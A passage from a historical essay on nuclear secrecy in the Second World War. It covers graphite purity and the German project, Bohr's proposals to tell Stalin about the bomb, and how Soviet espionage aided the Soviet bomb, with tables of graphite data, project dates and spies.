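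The Americans came close to giving up on graphite too. Within two weeks of Bothe's experiment, Fermi tested the ash of an American graphite and found less than half the absorption he expected from its boron content, which a physicist at National Carbon, the largest graphite manufacturer, had measured for Szilard. Szilard guessed that the boron was boiling away, but the physicist disagreed. National Carbon also told Szilard that making boron-free graphite would take more research than it thought desirable. In a funding request that February, Szilard wrote that beryllium and heavy water looked more promising. Fermi's secret value of 3.0 millibarns is very close to the modern one, but that was probably a lucky result of errors in the experiment, since the graphite he used contained boron. Physicists in Chicago got 4.9 millibarns when they repeated the measurement in 1942.

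Unusually pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania, which the Speer company was already using for electrodes, made graphite usable. In May 1942 a test structure in Chicago made with Speer's graphite reached a k of 0.995. The government then gave the physicists the highest priority in war production and took over National Carbon's capacity. National Carbon raised its furnace temperatures from 2,400°C to about 3,000°C and had its workers' clothes washed in boron-free soap. The figures below are the corrected ones from Park and colleagues.

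| Graphite | Absorption (millibarns) | Impurities, as equivalent boron (parts per million by weight) |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens electrographite, tested by Bothe | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| National Carbon, ordinary grade | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| U.S. Graphite | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| Speer | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| National Carbon, made for the reactor in 1942 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Pure carbon | 3.2 | none |

Siemens's best graphite contained about twice as much impurity as the worst American kind on the list. At 7.7 millibarns, it was at Höcker's limit, which he had calculated for infinitely large plates. A reactor built from it would have been far bigger than Fermi's, if it worked at all.

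Heavy water was a sensible alternative to graphite. Höcker calculated that it would multiply neutrons about ten times as well as carbon. According to Ord, a heavy-water reactor needs one or two tonnes of uranium, against about 50 for a graphite one. After invading Norway, Germany controlled the only large plant that made heavy water, and by 1942 the army was planning to raise its output from one ton a year to four or five. The Allies prevented this by repeatedly sabotaging the plant. The sabotage probably did more to deny Germany a moderator than any result Fermi withheld from publication.

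Weart's view still has some merit. National Carbon also thought purer graphite was impracticable until the government insisted on it. If Fermi had published his measurement of 3.0 millibarns in 1940, Bothe would have had an American result that agreed with Heisenberg's estimate rather than his own. He might then have taken boron seriously a year before the army did, when Germany was less desperate for coke and manpower than it later became. However, Ord reports that Soviet physicists correctly measured how good a moderator graphite was and published the result in the *Physical Review* in 1940. No one in Germany appears to have noticed, though they might have paid more attention to Fermi.

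Withholding the carbon value may have misled Britain more than Germany. The members of Joliot's group who escaped to England were committed to heavy water, and the British, who had also measured graphite wrongly, followed their lead. The Americans later told the British about the mistake.

### The other papers, and the decision of 1942

Secrecy about plutonium delayed Germany very little. According to Ord, German scientists had their own version of Turner's idea in July 1940, about two months after Turner wrote to Szilard. They isolated neptunium by May 1941 and looked for plutonium, but had no neutron source strong enough to make a detectable amount. The British worked out the idea in early 1941. Only the Soviet Union went without it for long, until spies supplied it in 1943.

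Szilard's reactor paper may have been the most useful one to withhold. It very probably relied on the lattice of uranium lumps he had worked out in July 1939. The Germans mostly tested alternating layers of uranium and moderator, which Ord thinks undoubtedly slowed them down. They tried a lattice only in February 1945 and came very close to a self-sustaining reaction a few weeks before Allied troops arrived. Soviet physicists had considered only uniform mixtures, which cannot work with natural uranium, and they gave up on a natural-uranium reactor until 1943. When they learned through espionage that the Americans and British were using natural uranium, they thought of the lattice almost at once. Publishing the paper in 1940 might have spared both countries years of work on inferior designs, but only if the right people had read it.

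Even with a working reactor, Germany would have needed something like the plants at Oak Ridge or Hanford to make a bomb. After the defeats outside Moscow in December 1941 and the American entry into the war, the army said it could justify the uranium work only if an application was certain in the foreseeable future. Its February report gave no such assurance. The army handed the research to the civilian education ministry, and the physicists concentrated on heavy water. In Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway’s Interview*, Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, says that when the armaments minister Albert Speer asked Heisenberg in 1942 how much money he needed, Heisenberg named a very small sum. Speer concluded that the physicists were not serious. Holloway has seen an estimate that about 1,000 people worked on the German project altogether, less than a hundredth of the American workforce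 at its peak.

Historians disagree about why the Germans asked for so little. Mark Walker writes that legends about the German project persist, and Park and colleagues say he discredited the uncritical acceptance of Heisenberg's claims. In *Heisenberg, the bomb and the historical record*, a critic accuses Walker of suppressing evidence that Heisenberg got the critical mass badly wrong. In the interview, Holloway says some people think Heisenberg knew the answer and concealed it, while others think he never worked it out. He also mentions a position in between, that Heisenberg was not eager enough for a bomb to make the effort.

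If Heisenberg really thought a bomb needed tons of fissile material, the most valuable secret was Frisch and Peierls's calculation that kilograms would be enough. They reported it to the British government in a memorandum in March 1940, a decision in which Breit's committee had no part, and it never reached Germany. Even if the German government had known the right figure, it would still have faced several years of construction, and it expected the war to be decided sooner.

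According to MIRI's summary, Grace concluded that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but may not have made much difference because the project was far behind for unrelated reasons. The graphite evidence published since then strengthens the second half of that judgement. The words "in expectation" matter because nobody in America could know in June 1940 that Germany, which had just defeated France and had an army office for nuclear research, would decline to build a bomb. Withholding a few papers caused some argument and deprived the physicists of some credit, but these were minor drawbacks for a precaution against a danger that turned out to be smaller than they feared.

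German secrecy may also have harmed Germany's own project. The army distributed the project's reports only to people it thought needed them, and Bothe apparently never learned directly that Hanle had found boron in his graphite. When Bothe published the experiment in 1944, he still mentioned boron only as a small possibility.

### Overlooked papers and a conspicuous silence

Other useful published results went unnoticed, as the Soviet paper on moderators had. McMillan and Abelson's letter on neptunium, which caused such alarm, seems to have helped no one at the time. Soviet physicists used it only three years later, after learning through espionage that plutonium was important. German chemists published their own discovery of neptunium in 1942, again without any visible effect. That same year, a German physicist accidentally printed the correct absorption for carbon in a compendium of neutron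 data when he attributed Heisenberg's theoretical value of 3 millibarns to Bothe, who had measured more than twice that.

Published work did sometimes reach physicists who could use it. Peierls published a method for calculating critical mass before he and Frisch used it in their secret memorandum, and he recalled wondering whether he should publish it. Holloway says in the Nuclear Museum interview that Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, two physicists in Leningrad, relied on that paper when they calculated in 1941 that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of uranium-235. The German invasion interrupted their work before they could publish it. Peierls's paper seems to have been used because Zeldovich and Khariton were already working on the same problem, whereas hardly anyone outside America was looking for what neptunium decays into.

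The censorship also gave physicists a clue, because they could see that papers on fission had stopped appearing. It was public, too. TIME reported during the war that the National Academy of Sciences had announced "voluntary censorship" of American scientific publications, and that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one because there was so little unclassified research to print.

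Ord writes that Soviet physicists realised in 1940 that the Americans must be working on a bomb, because the names of prominent physicists and chemists had begun to disappear from the journals. That date is probably too early, since Breit's committee started work only that summer and a gap in the literature takes time to notice. In February 1941 the Soviet physicist Maslov still based his case for military work on uranium on numerous recent papers, most of them from abroad (*Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR*, 1941).

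Georgy Flerov is the person documented as having inferred a secret project from the missing papers. He was a young physicist who had helped discover in 1940 that uranium occasionally splits without a neutron striking it. According to the biographical entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, he was an air force lieutenant when he noticed that articles on uranium had vanished from foreign journals, and he wrote to scientists and officials in 1941 and 1942. The New York Review of Books, reviewing Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb*, gives a more exact sequence. After failing to persuade his colleagues and the government to resume nuclear research, Flerov found no new papers on nuclear physics in the American journals, correctly concluded that there was a secret project, and wrote to Stalin in April 1942. He may have drawn the conclusion some months earlier, but 1942 is the better date for when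 it reached the Soviet leadership, if it did.

In his letter to Stalin, Flerov warned that once the West had a bomb, it would be too late to argue about who was to blame for abandoning the work in the Soviet Union. The Nuclear Museum's *Georgy Flerov* notes that it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter. Stalin did sign a directive on 28 September 1942 to investigate a uranium bomb, but Holloway connects it with intelligence reports, including one about German work. In October 1941, Soviet agents had also sent Moscow a British report on how to build a bomb, so the government already had much better evidence than a gap in the journals when Flerov wrote.

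## Why did Bohr want the Soviet Union told about the bomb?

While Soviet agents were collecting reports on the bomb, Niels Bohr was trying to persuade Roosevelt and Churchill to tell Stalin about it themselves. In 1939, Bohr had thought that making a bomb would take the entire efforts of a country. He then spent more than three years in occupied Denmark and knew nothing of the American project. He escaped to Sweden at the end of September 1943, and three weeks later the British flew him to England. James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron, told him what the Americans were building.

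Bohr went on to Los Alamos as a consultant. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's wartime director, described Bohr's thinking in a 1964 talk, transcribed in Meade (2023), *J. Robert Oppenheimer*. Bohr's first serious question on arriving was whether the bomb was really big enough. He wondered whether it would make war intolerable, and he cared more about what would happen between the Allies afterwards than about its use against Germany or Japan.

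### What Bohr proposed

Bohr made his case in a memorandum to Roosevelt dated 3 July 1944 and a second dated 24 March 1945. His *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950) includes long passages from both. The memoranda are hard to follow, and Oppenheimer remarked that even very wise men could fail to know what Bohr was talking about.

Bohr's argument begins with how short the American lead would be, though he gave no number of years. He wrote that the project, though immense, had proved far smaller than people might have expected, and that researchers kept finding easier ways to make fissile material and increase its effects. By March 1945 he thought that any nation with great industrial resources might be able to make such weapons in the very near future. The United States would therefore face a permanent danger once its temporary advantage ended.

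Bohr also expected the wartime alliance to break down. In the memorandum he mentioned only "conflicting attitudes towards social and economic problems", but Oppenheimer had no doubt that Bohr meant Russia. If each side could prepare such weapons in secret, each would have to assume that the other was doing so. Bohr concluded that only openness about industry and military preparations, as well as science, could prevent a race. He conceded that governments were unlikely to agree to this unless they all received a guarantee of common security in return.

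Bohr wanted the United States to approach the Soviet Union before the bomb was ready. He thought that while the Allies were fighting a common enemy, the United States could raise the matter as friendly advice. If it waited until competing preparations were far advanced, the approach would look like coercion, which no great nation would accept. He also thought each government could find out whether the others were sincere only by discussing concessions with them.

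Bohr's proposed first approach would have disclosed very little. In March 1945 he suggested asking each government what its attitude would be if the possibilities of atomic physics, already widely known in outline, were realized on a scale that required exceptional action. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe a somewhat bolder proposal, in which the United States would tell the Soviet Union that the project existed and begin negotiating. Neither version required handing over a bomb design or a method of separating uranium, and Bohr wrote that his initiative would not impede the military work. Exchange of scientific information and access to factories would come later, under an agreement that bound everyone.

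According to Oppenheimer, Bohr wanted somebody with Roosevelt's authority to speak to Stalin, or to somebody with Stalin's authority. He did not want to tell the public about the bomb until the governments had agreed and the weapon existed.

### How Roosevelt and Churchill rejected it

Bohr had the support of Sir John Anderson, the British minister responsible for the atomic project, and Felix Frankfurter, a US Supreme Court justice close to Roosevelt. Early in 1944 Frankfurter described Bohr's ideas to the president, who seemed interested. Bohr took the news to London in April and found a letter from the Soviet physicist Pyotr Kapitsa inviting him to Russia. He concluded that the Russians were interested in nuclear energy and sent a friendly but cautious reply.

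Churchill had already reacted badly when Anderson raised the subject, and his meeting with Bohr in May went no better. Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell (the Frederick Lindemann to whom Szilard had proposed a secrecy pact in 1935), did not prepare him for the conversation, and Bohr had little chance to speak. Bohr then sent Churchill a letter, Bohr (1944), *Bohr Letter to Churchill*, which reported on the American work and warned of future competition.

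Bohr met Roosevelt in late August and came away greatly encouraged. About three weeks later, Churchill visited Roosevelt at his home in Hyde Park, New York, and the two men initialled a short agreement. *Hyde Park Aide-Mémoire* (Roosevelt and Churchill, 1944) rejected "the suggestion that the world should be informed" with a view to international control. The two leaders agreed to keep the matter in the utmost secrecy and to continue American and British collaboration after the war. They also agreed that they might use the bomb against Japan "after mature consideration". They ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities and steps to make sure he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians".

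Roosevelt and Churchill rejected Bohr's proposal partly because they thought he wanted to inform the world, which he had not suggested. Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, also misunderstood him. Bush met with Roosevelt and Cherwell on 22 September, and *Bush's Memo of Conference* (Bush, 1944) records his belief that Bohr wanted immediate disclosure, a threat against Germany, and a peace maintained by British and American control of the bomb. The last of these is close to the opposite of what Bohr had written.

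But Churchill would probably have rejected an accurate version too. The US Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control* recounts that he wanted an Anglo-American monopoly to secure the peace. He and Roosevelt had agreed at Quebec in August 1943 that neither country would tell a third party about the bomb without the other's consent, so Churchill could have refused even if Bohr had fully persuaded Roosevelt.

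The suspicion of Bohr himself was harder to justify. Bush and Cherwell spoke up for him on 22 September. The next day Bush saw Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the Manhattan Project, and wrote in his *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (Atomic Archive, 1944) that they both saw little danger of Bohr being indiscreet about the more secret parts. Zaidi and Dafoe nevertheless list Bohr among the people whom Groves discredited as careless with secrets or even treasonous, so Groves may have changed his mind or said different things to different people. The British eventually cleared Bohr, but he never spoke to Roosevelt again. In the 1990s the former Soviet intelligence officer Pavel Sudoplatov revived the accusation, alleging that Bohr had passed atomic secrets to Moscow. The Cold War International History Project (1994) devoted part of an issue to the controversy after the original Soviet report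 of a 1945 approach to Bohr came to light.

Roosevelt did not show the Hyde Park agreement to his advisers. After he died in April 1945, no responsible American official had an authenticated copy, according to an editorial note to *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*. The Americans had to ask the British for a photograph of it. American officials had been discussing for months whether to approach the Soviet Union, unaware that Roosevelt had ruled it out in writing.

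### Similar proposals from inside the project

At the meeting of 22 September, Roosevelt had alarmed Bush by talking of sharing everything with Britain after the war. Bush feared this would provoke the Soviet Union into an all-out effort to build a bomb. On 30 September he and James Conant, his deputy in the atomic work, sent a memorandum to Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. Burr (2005), in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*, notes that two historians trace the memorandum to Bush and Conant's concern about Roosevelt's "cavalier" faith in a lasting monopoly.

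Bush and Conant estimated that the Soviet Union could develop a bomb in three or four years. They proposed a free exchange of all scientific information through an international organisation, whose inspectors could enter any atomic laboratory, industrial plant or military facility in the world. Manufacturing and military details would stay secret. Their proposal was more definite about what to share and inspect than Bohr's July memorandum, but it had even less effect. Neither Bush nor Stimson ever forwarded it to Roosevelt.

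The Committee on Political and Social Problems, a group of project scientists in Chicago, reached similar conclusions in June 1945. The physicist James Franck chaired the group, and Szilard was a member. The Franck Report described them as a small group of citizens who knew of a grave danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware". It argued that secrecy could protect the United States for only a few years. Bohr had asked only for a private conversation between governments, but the Franck group also opposed a surprise attack on Japan and proposed demonstrating the bomb to other countries first. They thought an unannounced attack would destroy the trust needed for an agreement.

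The government briefly seemed open to a smaller step. On 21 June the Interim Committee, which Stimson had set up to advise on atomic policy, recommended telling the Soviet Union that the United States was working on an atomic bomb and expected to use it against Japan. The president might add that he hoped for later discussions about making the weapon an aid to peace. American and British officials also considered what to do if Stalin asked for more. Bundy and Makins noted in the record of their joint committee that President Truman might reply that he was not prepared to take the matter further for the time being.

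In the end, Truman told Stalin almost nothing. After a session of the Potsdam Conference on 24 July, he walked over without his interpreter and mentioned that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. Stalin said he was glad to hear it and hoped they would use it well against Japan. Truman did not call it an atomic bomb or mention any talks. Oppenheimer said the purpose was to avoid the worst reproaches for secrecy and double-dealing, a much narrower aim than Bohr's.

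Stimson had opposed further disclosure at Potsdam. In a paper he gave Truman that month, he advised going slowly with any disclosure until the Soviet government allowed its citizens basic liberties, and using the American head start to bring that about. By September, when he was about to retire, he had reversed his position. In *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, Stimson (1945) argued that demanding internal reform would only cause resentment. He warned that if the Americans kept negotiating with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip", Soviet suspicion would grow and so would the effort to build a bomb.

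He recommended that the United States talk with Britain and then make an offer directly to the Soviet Union before any approach to the United Nations, because he thought the Soviet government would not take a conference of small nations seriously. Under his proposal, the United States would stop making and improving bombs if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. It might also impound its existing bombs if all three countries agreed that none would use one without the consent of the others. They could exchange the commercial benefits of atomic energy, and the United States would not have to explain how to build a bomb.

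Stimson accepted that the Soviet Union might get a bomb slightly sooner as a result. He put the American lead at four to twenty years and thought its exact length mattered far less than whether the two countries trusted each other at the end of it. "The only way you can make a man trustworthy is to trust him," he wrote. *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman* agreed with him completely. The twenty-year estimate came from Groves and appealed to people who wanted to rely on the monopoly. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb just under four years after Stimson wrote.

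### What could telling Stalin have added?

Stalin already knew that the project existed. He had been aware of the British work since 1941. Roosevelt knew by September 1943 at the latest that Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project (International Churchill Society, 2013). So when he agreed at Hyde Park to keep the matter from the Russians, he knew that they had already learned part of the secret.

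Stalin already knew about the bomb project from his spies, which strengthens the case for disclosure because Roosevelt would have given away little by telling him. The case is weaker in that Stalin would have learned little about the bomb, though he would have learned that the Americans were willing to discuss it with him. He could see that his allies were building the weapon and hiding it from him, but he could hardly complain without revealing his spying. A formal disclosure would at least have allowed the two governments to talk about the bomb.

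The main practical objection is that telling Stalin a little and refusing him the rest might have been worse than telling him nothing. Hillsdale College, in an account of the wartime atomic relationship, argues that a refusal to share would have made him more suspicious and perhaps led to a quarrel. Churchill imagined Stalin thanking Truman at Potsdam and asking to send a Soviet expert the next morning. Bohr would have needed an answer to that request, and the only one in the passages he published is that a fuller exchange would follow an agreement on control.

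Events in 1945 suggest the fear was exaggerated. Stalin asked no questions at Potsdam. That December, James Byrnes, the secretary of state, raised international control with the Soviet government. He was afraid they would ask him how to make a bomb, but Oppenheimer said they were much less eager to discuss it than Byrnes was. Stalin had other ways of finding out, though, and a show of indifference suited him. Even so, in 1944 he might have asked for an expert's visit just to test whether Roosevelt meant what he said.

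Disclosure might also have sped up the Soviet project. Stalin had received reports from his spies for years but had given his physicists little money. After Hiroshima he told Igor Kurchatov, the head of the project, "Ask for whatever you like", according to the Carnegie Corporation's (1995) summary of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb*. If Roosevelt had personally told Stalin in 1944 that the weapon was important enough to need a new kind of international agreement, Stalin might have taken the spies' reports more seriously a year earlier. This is conjecture, and nobody in 1944 could have promised Stalin that the bomb would work.

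Oppenheimer, who admired Bohr's plan, said nothing he knew of Stalin's behaviour gave "any shred of hope" that it would have changed Soviet policy. Holloway's evidence supports this view. In American Experience's *Soviet Reactions to Hiroshima*, he says that Stalin and the Soviet leadership basically saw the bombing as directed against them. In his book, he describes Stalin as worried that the bomb had changed the balance of power and would let the United States shape the postwar settlement. A warning in 1944 would not have removed that worry, because the United States would still have had a weapon the Soviet Union lacked. Stalin would very probably have built a bomb whatever Roosevelt told him.

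A more modest argument for Bohr's position is that early disclosure would have improved the tone of later talks. When the United States presented a plan for international control in 1946, it had already used the bomb twice and had concealed it from the Soviet Union, its ally, throughout the war. Bohr had warned that an offer made in such circumstances would look like coercion. Oppenheimer also thought that following Bohr's advice might have freed the Americans from a "rather sleazy sense of omnipotence" and from delusions about how well secrecy worked. That is plausible, given how many officials believed Groves's estimate that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. But a better tone would not have settled the disputes over Eastern Europe, Iran and Turkey, and Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that there were more than enough reasons for the 1946 negotiations to fail.

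### Could openness replace inspection?

Even if both governments wanted an agreement, each would have needed a way to check that the other was keeping it. Bohr hoped that openness would provide much of that check. If scientists everywhere published freely and visited one another, other countries could detect a secret weapons programme when the physicists working on it stopped doing so. Georgy Flerov had made a similar inference when he noticed that fission papers were missing from American journals, though he could not tell from this what the Americans were building or how far they had got.

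Bush had a similar idea about germ warfare. In October 1944 he suggested to Conant that regular international conferences on epidemics would give the world a fair chance of noticing a secret programme, and he privately saw the conferences as an "entering wedge" for controlling the bomb. Wellerstein (2012), in *Biological Warfare*, considers both men too optimistic. "An invitation to a conference is not a verification mechanism," he writes. He argues that a state can run a shadow programme and that some scientists will happily deceive their colleagues.

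The criticism applies better to Bush's conferences than to some of Bohr's proposals. In March 1945 Bohr wanted every major technical enterprise, industrial or military, open to international control, with a standing committee of experts to keep the rules up to date. He argued that making fissile material required such distinctive efforts that inspectors with a right of entry could supervise it effectively. His argument had considerable merit, because Oak Ridge and Hanford had taken about 80 per cent of the project's money, and a rival would have struggled to hide plants on that scale from inspectors with access.

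Bohr did not explain how countries would get from secrecy to inspection. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that his 1944 proposal had nothing specific on stages, verification, or what would happen to raw materials and existing plants and weapons. The order mattered because each side took a risk by going first. The Soviet Union would expose its weaknesses if it opened its factories while the Americans kept their bombs, and the Americans would have to trust a police state that had not yet let anyone in if they gave up their bombs first. Bush produced a staged plan in November 1945, and the order of the stages became one of the main disputes in 1946.

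Openness would also have required more change from the Soviet Union than from the West. Bohr acknowledged this in 1950, referring to countries that were building new societies "in temporary seclusion", by which he clearly meant the Soviet Union. In July 1945, Stimson had told Truman more bluntly that no control organisation could work if it had to rely on a government with a secret political police. Bohr hoped that the offer of security and a share in atomic industry would persuade Stalin to accept the change, though nothing in the Soviet record before 1945 suggested that he would.

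After the 1946 talks failed, Bohr decided that openness had to come first. In 1948 he urged George Marshall, by then secretary of state, to offer the Soviet Union full mutual access to information. He argued that the offer would do good even if Stalin refused it, since refusing would amount to admitting that the Soviet system could not withstand inspection. This answered sceptics better than his 1944 case had, because it did not depend on Stalin's good faith, but by then it was more useful for winning an argument than for preventing an arms race. Marshall did not make the offer. Bohr took his case to the public in the open letter of June 1950, ten months after the first Soviet test. *On the publication of Niels Bohr's "Open Letter to the United Nations"* (Suvorov, 1985) introduced the letter's first publication in Russian, 35 years later.

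## How much time did espionage save the Soviet Union?

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949. The bomb was a copy of the plutonium weapon that the Americans had tested in New Mexico 49 months earlier. Soviet agents had been reporting on the British and American work since 1941, and most historians think the bomb came sooner because of them. They disagree about how much sooner, because nobody can know how the project would have gone without the spies, and for much of the time a lack of uranium held it back more than a lack of information.

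### A slow start, and Hiroshima

Soviet nuclear physicists were close behind their Western colleagues when the war reached them. The Academy of Sciences set up a commission on uranium in July 1940, and a month later Igor Kurchatov and three colleagues proposed work on using uranium in a chain reaction. Builders in Leningrad finished what was then Europe's largest cyclotron on 22 June 1941, the day Germany invaded. Kurchatov spent much of the rest of that year protecting warships from magnetic mines.

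Stalin ordered the uranium work to resume in September 1942, and Kurchatov became its scientific leader the following February. *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025) lists his initial resources, including a gram of radium, 20 kilograms of uranium, two lathes and ten apartments. In 1944 his laboratory employed 100 people, including support staff. That September he complained to Lavrentii Beria, the head of the secret police, that the situation was "completely unsatisfactory", especially in raw materials and isotope separation. Beria took charge of the project in December.

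The Soviet leaders had plenty of information by then. According to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an account of Holloway's book, an officer of the KGB (the later name of the Soviet security service) recalled that Beria had distrusted the reports from the beginning. He thought the enemy might be luring the Soviet Union into spending huge sums on work that had no future. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist spying at Los Alamos, reported that the Americans planned to test a bomb on 10 July 1945 and use it against Japan if it worked, but Stalin and Beria still saw no reason to hurry.

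Soviet leaders gave the bomb a higher priority after Hiroshima. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing, the government created a Special Committee under Beria to run all the atomic work, and Kurchatov could have almost anything he asked for. In 1950 the CIA estimated that as many as 460,000 people were working on the Soviet bomb.

Spies had given Stalin evidence that a bomb was feasible four years before Hiroshima. It was enough to start a small programme in 1942 but not a large one, because Beria could dismiss any document as a trick, which he could hardly do with a destroyed city. Ord's comparison with an auction in which every bidder pays fits well here, since after Hiroshima Stalin knew that his spending would produce a bomb. The spies contributed little to that certainty, and secrecy could not have prevented it once the United States had used the weapon.

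The table compares the two projects. The Soviet dates come from Kovalchuk and colleagues, and the American dates come partly from Ord and partly from Chernyshev (2025), who works at the Russian weapons laboratory in Sarov.

| Step | United States | Soviet Union | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government gives the bomb top priority | September 1942 | August 1945 | 2 years 11 months |
| First self-sustaining chain reaction | December 1942 | December 1946 | 4 years |
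| First large reactor for making plutonium | late 1944 | June 1948 | about 3½ years |
| First test | July 1945 | August 1949 | 4 years 1 month |

Kurchatov's experimental reactor in Moscow, F-1, contained 450 tons of graphite and nearly 50 tons of uranium. It sustained its first chain reaction on 25 December 1946. The production reactor, in the Urals, reached its design power in June 1948. A plant for extracting the plutonium opened that December and another for turning it into metal in February 1949, and by the middle of the year there was enough plutonium for a bomb. The Soviet project took 32 months from its first chain reaction to its first test, compared with 31 for the American project.

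### The spies and what they passed on

The next table lists the best-known atomic spies. Most of the dates come from Ord, and some of the details come from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *John Earl Haynes's Interview*, in which Haynes, a historian of Soviet espionage, describes how Soviet agencies recruited the spies. An initiator is the device at the centre of the bomb that releases neutrons to start the chain reaction.

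| Spy | Position | What he passed on |
|---|---|---|
| John Cairncross | Private secretary to the minister overseeing British atomic work | Summary of the British report on building a bomb, September 1941 |
| Klaus Fuchs | Physicist in the British project from 1941, in New York from late 1943 and at Los Alamos from August 1944 | Possibly the news that reactors could run on natural uranium and make plutonium, March 1943; gaseous diffusion, 1944; very detailed account of the implosion bomb, by October 1945 |
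| Theodore Hall | Junior physicist at Los Alamos, aged 19 | Description of the implosion bomb and of purifying plutonium, October 1944 |
| David Greenglass | Army machinist at Los Alamos | Explosive lenses and initiator, by September 1945 |
| George Koval | Army radiation-safety technician at Oak Ridge and later in Ohio | Initiator, probably 1945 |
| Oscar Seborer | Army electrical technician at Los Alamos from December 1944 | Unknown |

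Some of these dates are uncertain. According to Ord, Hall described implosion in October 1944, but Moscow did not learn that the technique could be useful until March 1945, so reports may have taken months to reach anyone who could use them. Soviet handlers also lost track of Fuchs when he moved to Los Alamos, and found him again only when he visited his sister.

Luck played a large part in the recruiting. Koval was born in America, studied engineering in Moscow and returned as an agent of Soviet military intelligence. The US Army, unaware of this, drafted him and assigned him to the Manhattan Project. The army also sent Greenglass to Los Alamos without knowing that his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, ran a network of industrial spies. The project employed hundreds of thousands of people, so it was almost bound to take on a few like them.

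With Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass, Moscow had a senior scientist, a junior scientist and a machinist reporting on the plutonium bomb, and it could compare their accounts to guard against disinformation. Fuchs was by far the most useful. Carr (2020), in *Oscar Seborer*, points out that Fuchs understood the physics of implosion and had helped design the gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, a combination almost unique among the senior researchers. Yulii Khariton, the chief designer of the Soviet bomb, later wrote that the whole Soviet people should be grateful to Fuchs.

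Nobody outside the intelligence services knew about Seborer until Klehr and Haynes (2019), in *Project SOLO and the Seborers*, found him in FBI files. In 1955 Isidore Needleman, a lawyer who had acted as Seborer's go-between, confided in an FBI informant. He wrote on a piece of paper that Seborer had handed over "the formula for the 'A' bomb", then burned the paper. After the New York Times suggested that Seborer knew more than the other three spies at Los Alamos, Carr, a historian there, looked into his work, which was mainly on the circuit that made the bomb's detonators fire at the same instant. Carr found no record of what Seborer stole and judged his information to be worth about as much as Greenglass's.

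Ord also lists a spy called Perseus, an unidentified physicist who is supposed to have passed on summaries of 237 secret American papers in the spring of 1943. Klehr and Haynes say that he never existed. The story comes from the memoirs of KGB officers published in the early 1990s, when Hall was still alive and the public did not know he had been a spy. Klehr and Haynes conclude that Russian intelligence invented Perseus to protect Hall, and chose details that would not fit him. In *Why spy?* (2015), Wellerstein still thought Perseus might be a hoax, a mistranslation or a real person, but by 2020 Carr reported a growing consensus that he did not exist. The papers seem to have been real, since Kurchatov praised a set of 237 documents in a 1943 report, so if there was no Perseus, somebody else supplied them.

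In September 1944 Kurchatov told Beria that he had spent the past month on 3,000 pages of new intelligence material. A Soviet estimate made after the war put the total at about 10,000 typewritten pages.

### What Kurchatov did with the reports

Kurchatov could not tell his colleagues that he was reading American and British secrets. According to Carnegie Quarterly, he instead proposed promising lines of research and suggested ideas in meetings and seminars, which other physicists followed up in their own work. He told a superior that the intelligence let the project bypass "many very labor-intensive phases of working out the problem".

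Isotope separation is a good example. TASS's *Russian intelligence declassifies batch of documents related to Soviet atomic project* (2025) quotes a 14-page memorandum by Kurchatov that the Russian foreign intelligence service released in October 2025. Soviet physicists and chemists had believed that centrifuges were by far the best way to separate uranium-235 and that diffusion through a membrane would hardly work for heavy elements, and their early research dealt only with centrifuges. The stolen papers treated diffusion as the only sensible method, which Kurchatov wrote was unexpected. By April 1945, a diffusion plant was one of his four main areas of work.

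Along with the data, the spies passed on a judgement against uranium centrifuges. This probably saved the Soviet project a good deal of frustration, because nobody managed to build a practical centrifuge during the war. But small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States succeeded soon afterwards with fairly minor changes, and Ord says their centrifuges were about 50 times as efficient as other methods. Although the judgement was wrong in the longer run, it made little difference to the date of the first Soviet bomb, which used plutonium.

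The most valuable hints were probably that a reactor could run on natural uranium and that it would produce plutonium. Both arrived in March 1943. Kurchatov still had to choose a moderator. His colleague Abram Alikhanov argued for heavy water, but Kurchatov insisted on graphite because he expected it to yield plutonium a year earlier. Kovalchuk and colleagues attribute the decision to Soviet experiments and a study of what industry could supply, though knowing that the Americans had already chosen graphite must have helped.

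Kurchatov's laboratory repeated the measurements and calculations that the spies sent, and used the spies' reports to check its results. Beria suspected a trick, and the Americans had misled the Soviet Union during the war. When it openly asked for a kilogram of purified uranium under the wartime aid programme, they deliberately sent impure material. Most of the researchers also did not know that there were spy reports to copy from.

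Repeating work is usually quicker than doing it for the first time. A physicist who knows that an experiment succeeded elsewhere can skip the alternatives and stop once the figures agree. Mark Kramer, a Cold War historian at Harvard, says in The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) that espionage helped Soviet scientists much more than they were willing to admit, by pointing them in the right direction and away from false leads.

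The Soviet project came closest to plain copying in the design of the bomb. In 1946 Khariton wrote a specification for a weapon built like Fat Man, the American plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki. The finished bomb weighed 4.7 tonnes, according to the Presidential Library's *The first Soviet atom bomb was tested*. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Soviet Council of Ministers Resolution, No. 1286-525* (1946), which Stalin signed that June, called for the plutonium bomb to be ready for testing by 1 January 1948 and a uranium gun bomb five months later. The project missed the plutonium bomb's deadline by almost 20 months.

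### Estimates of the time saved

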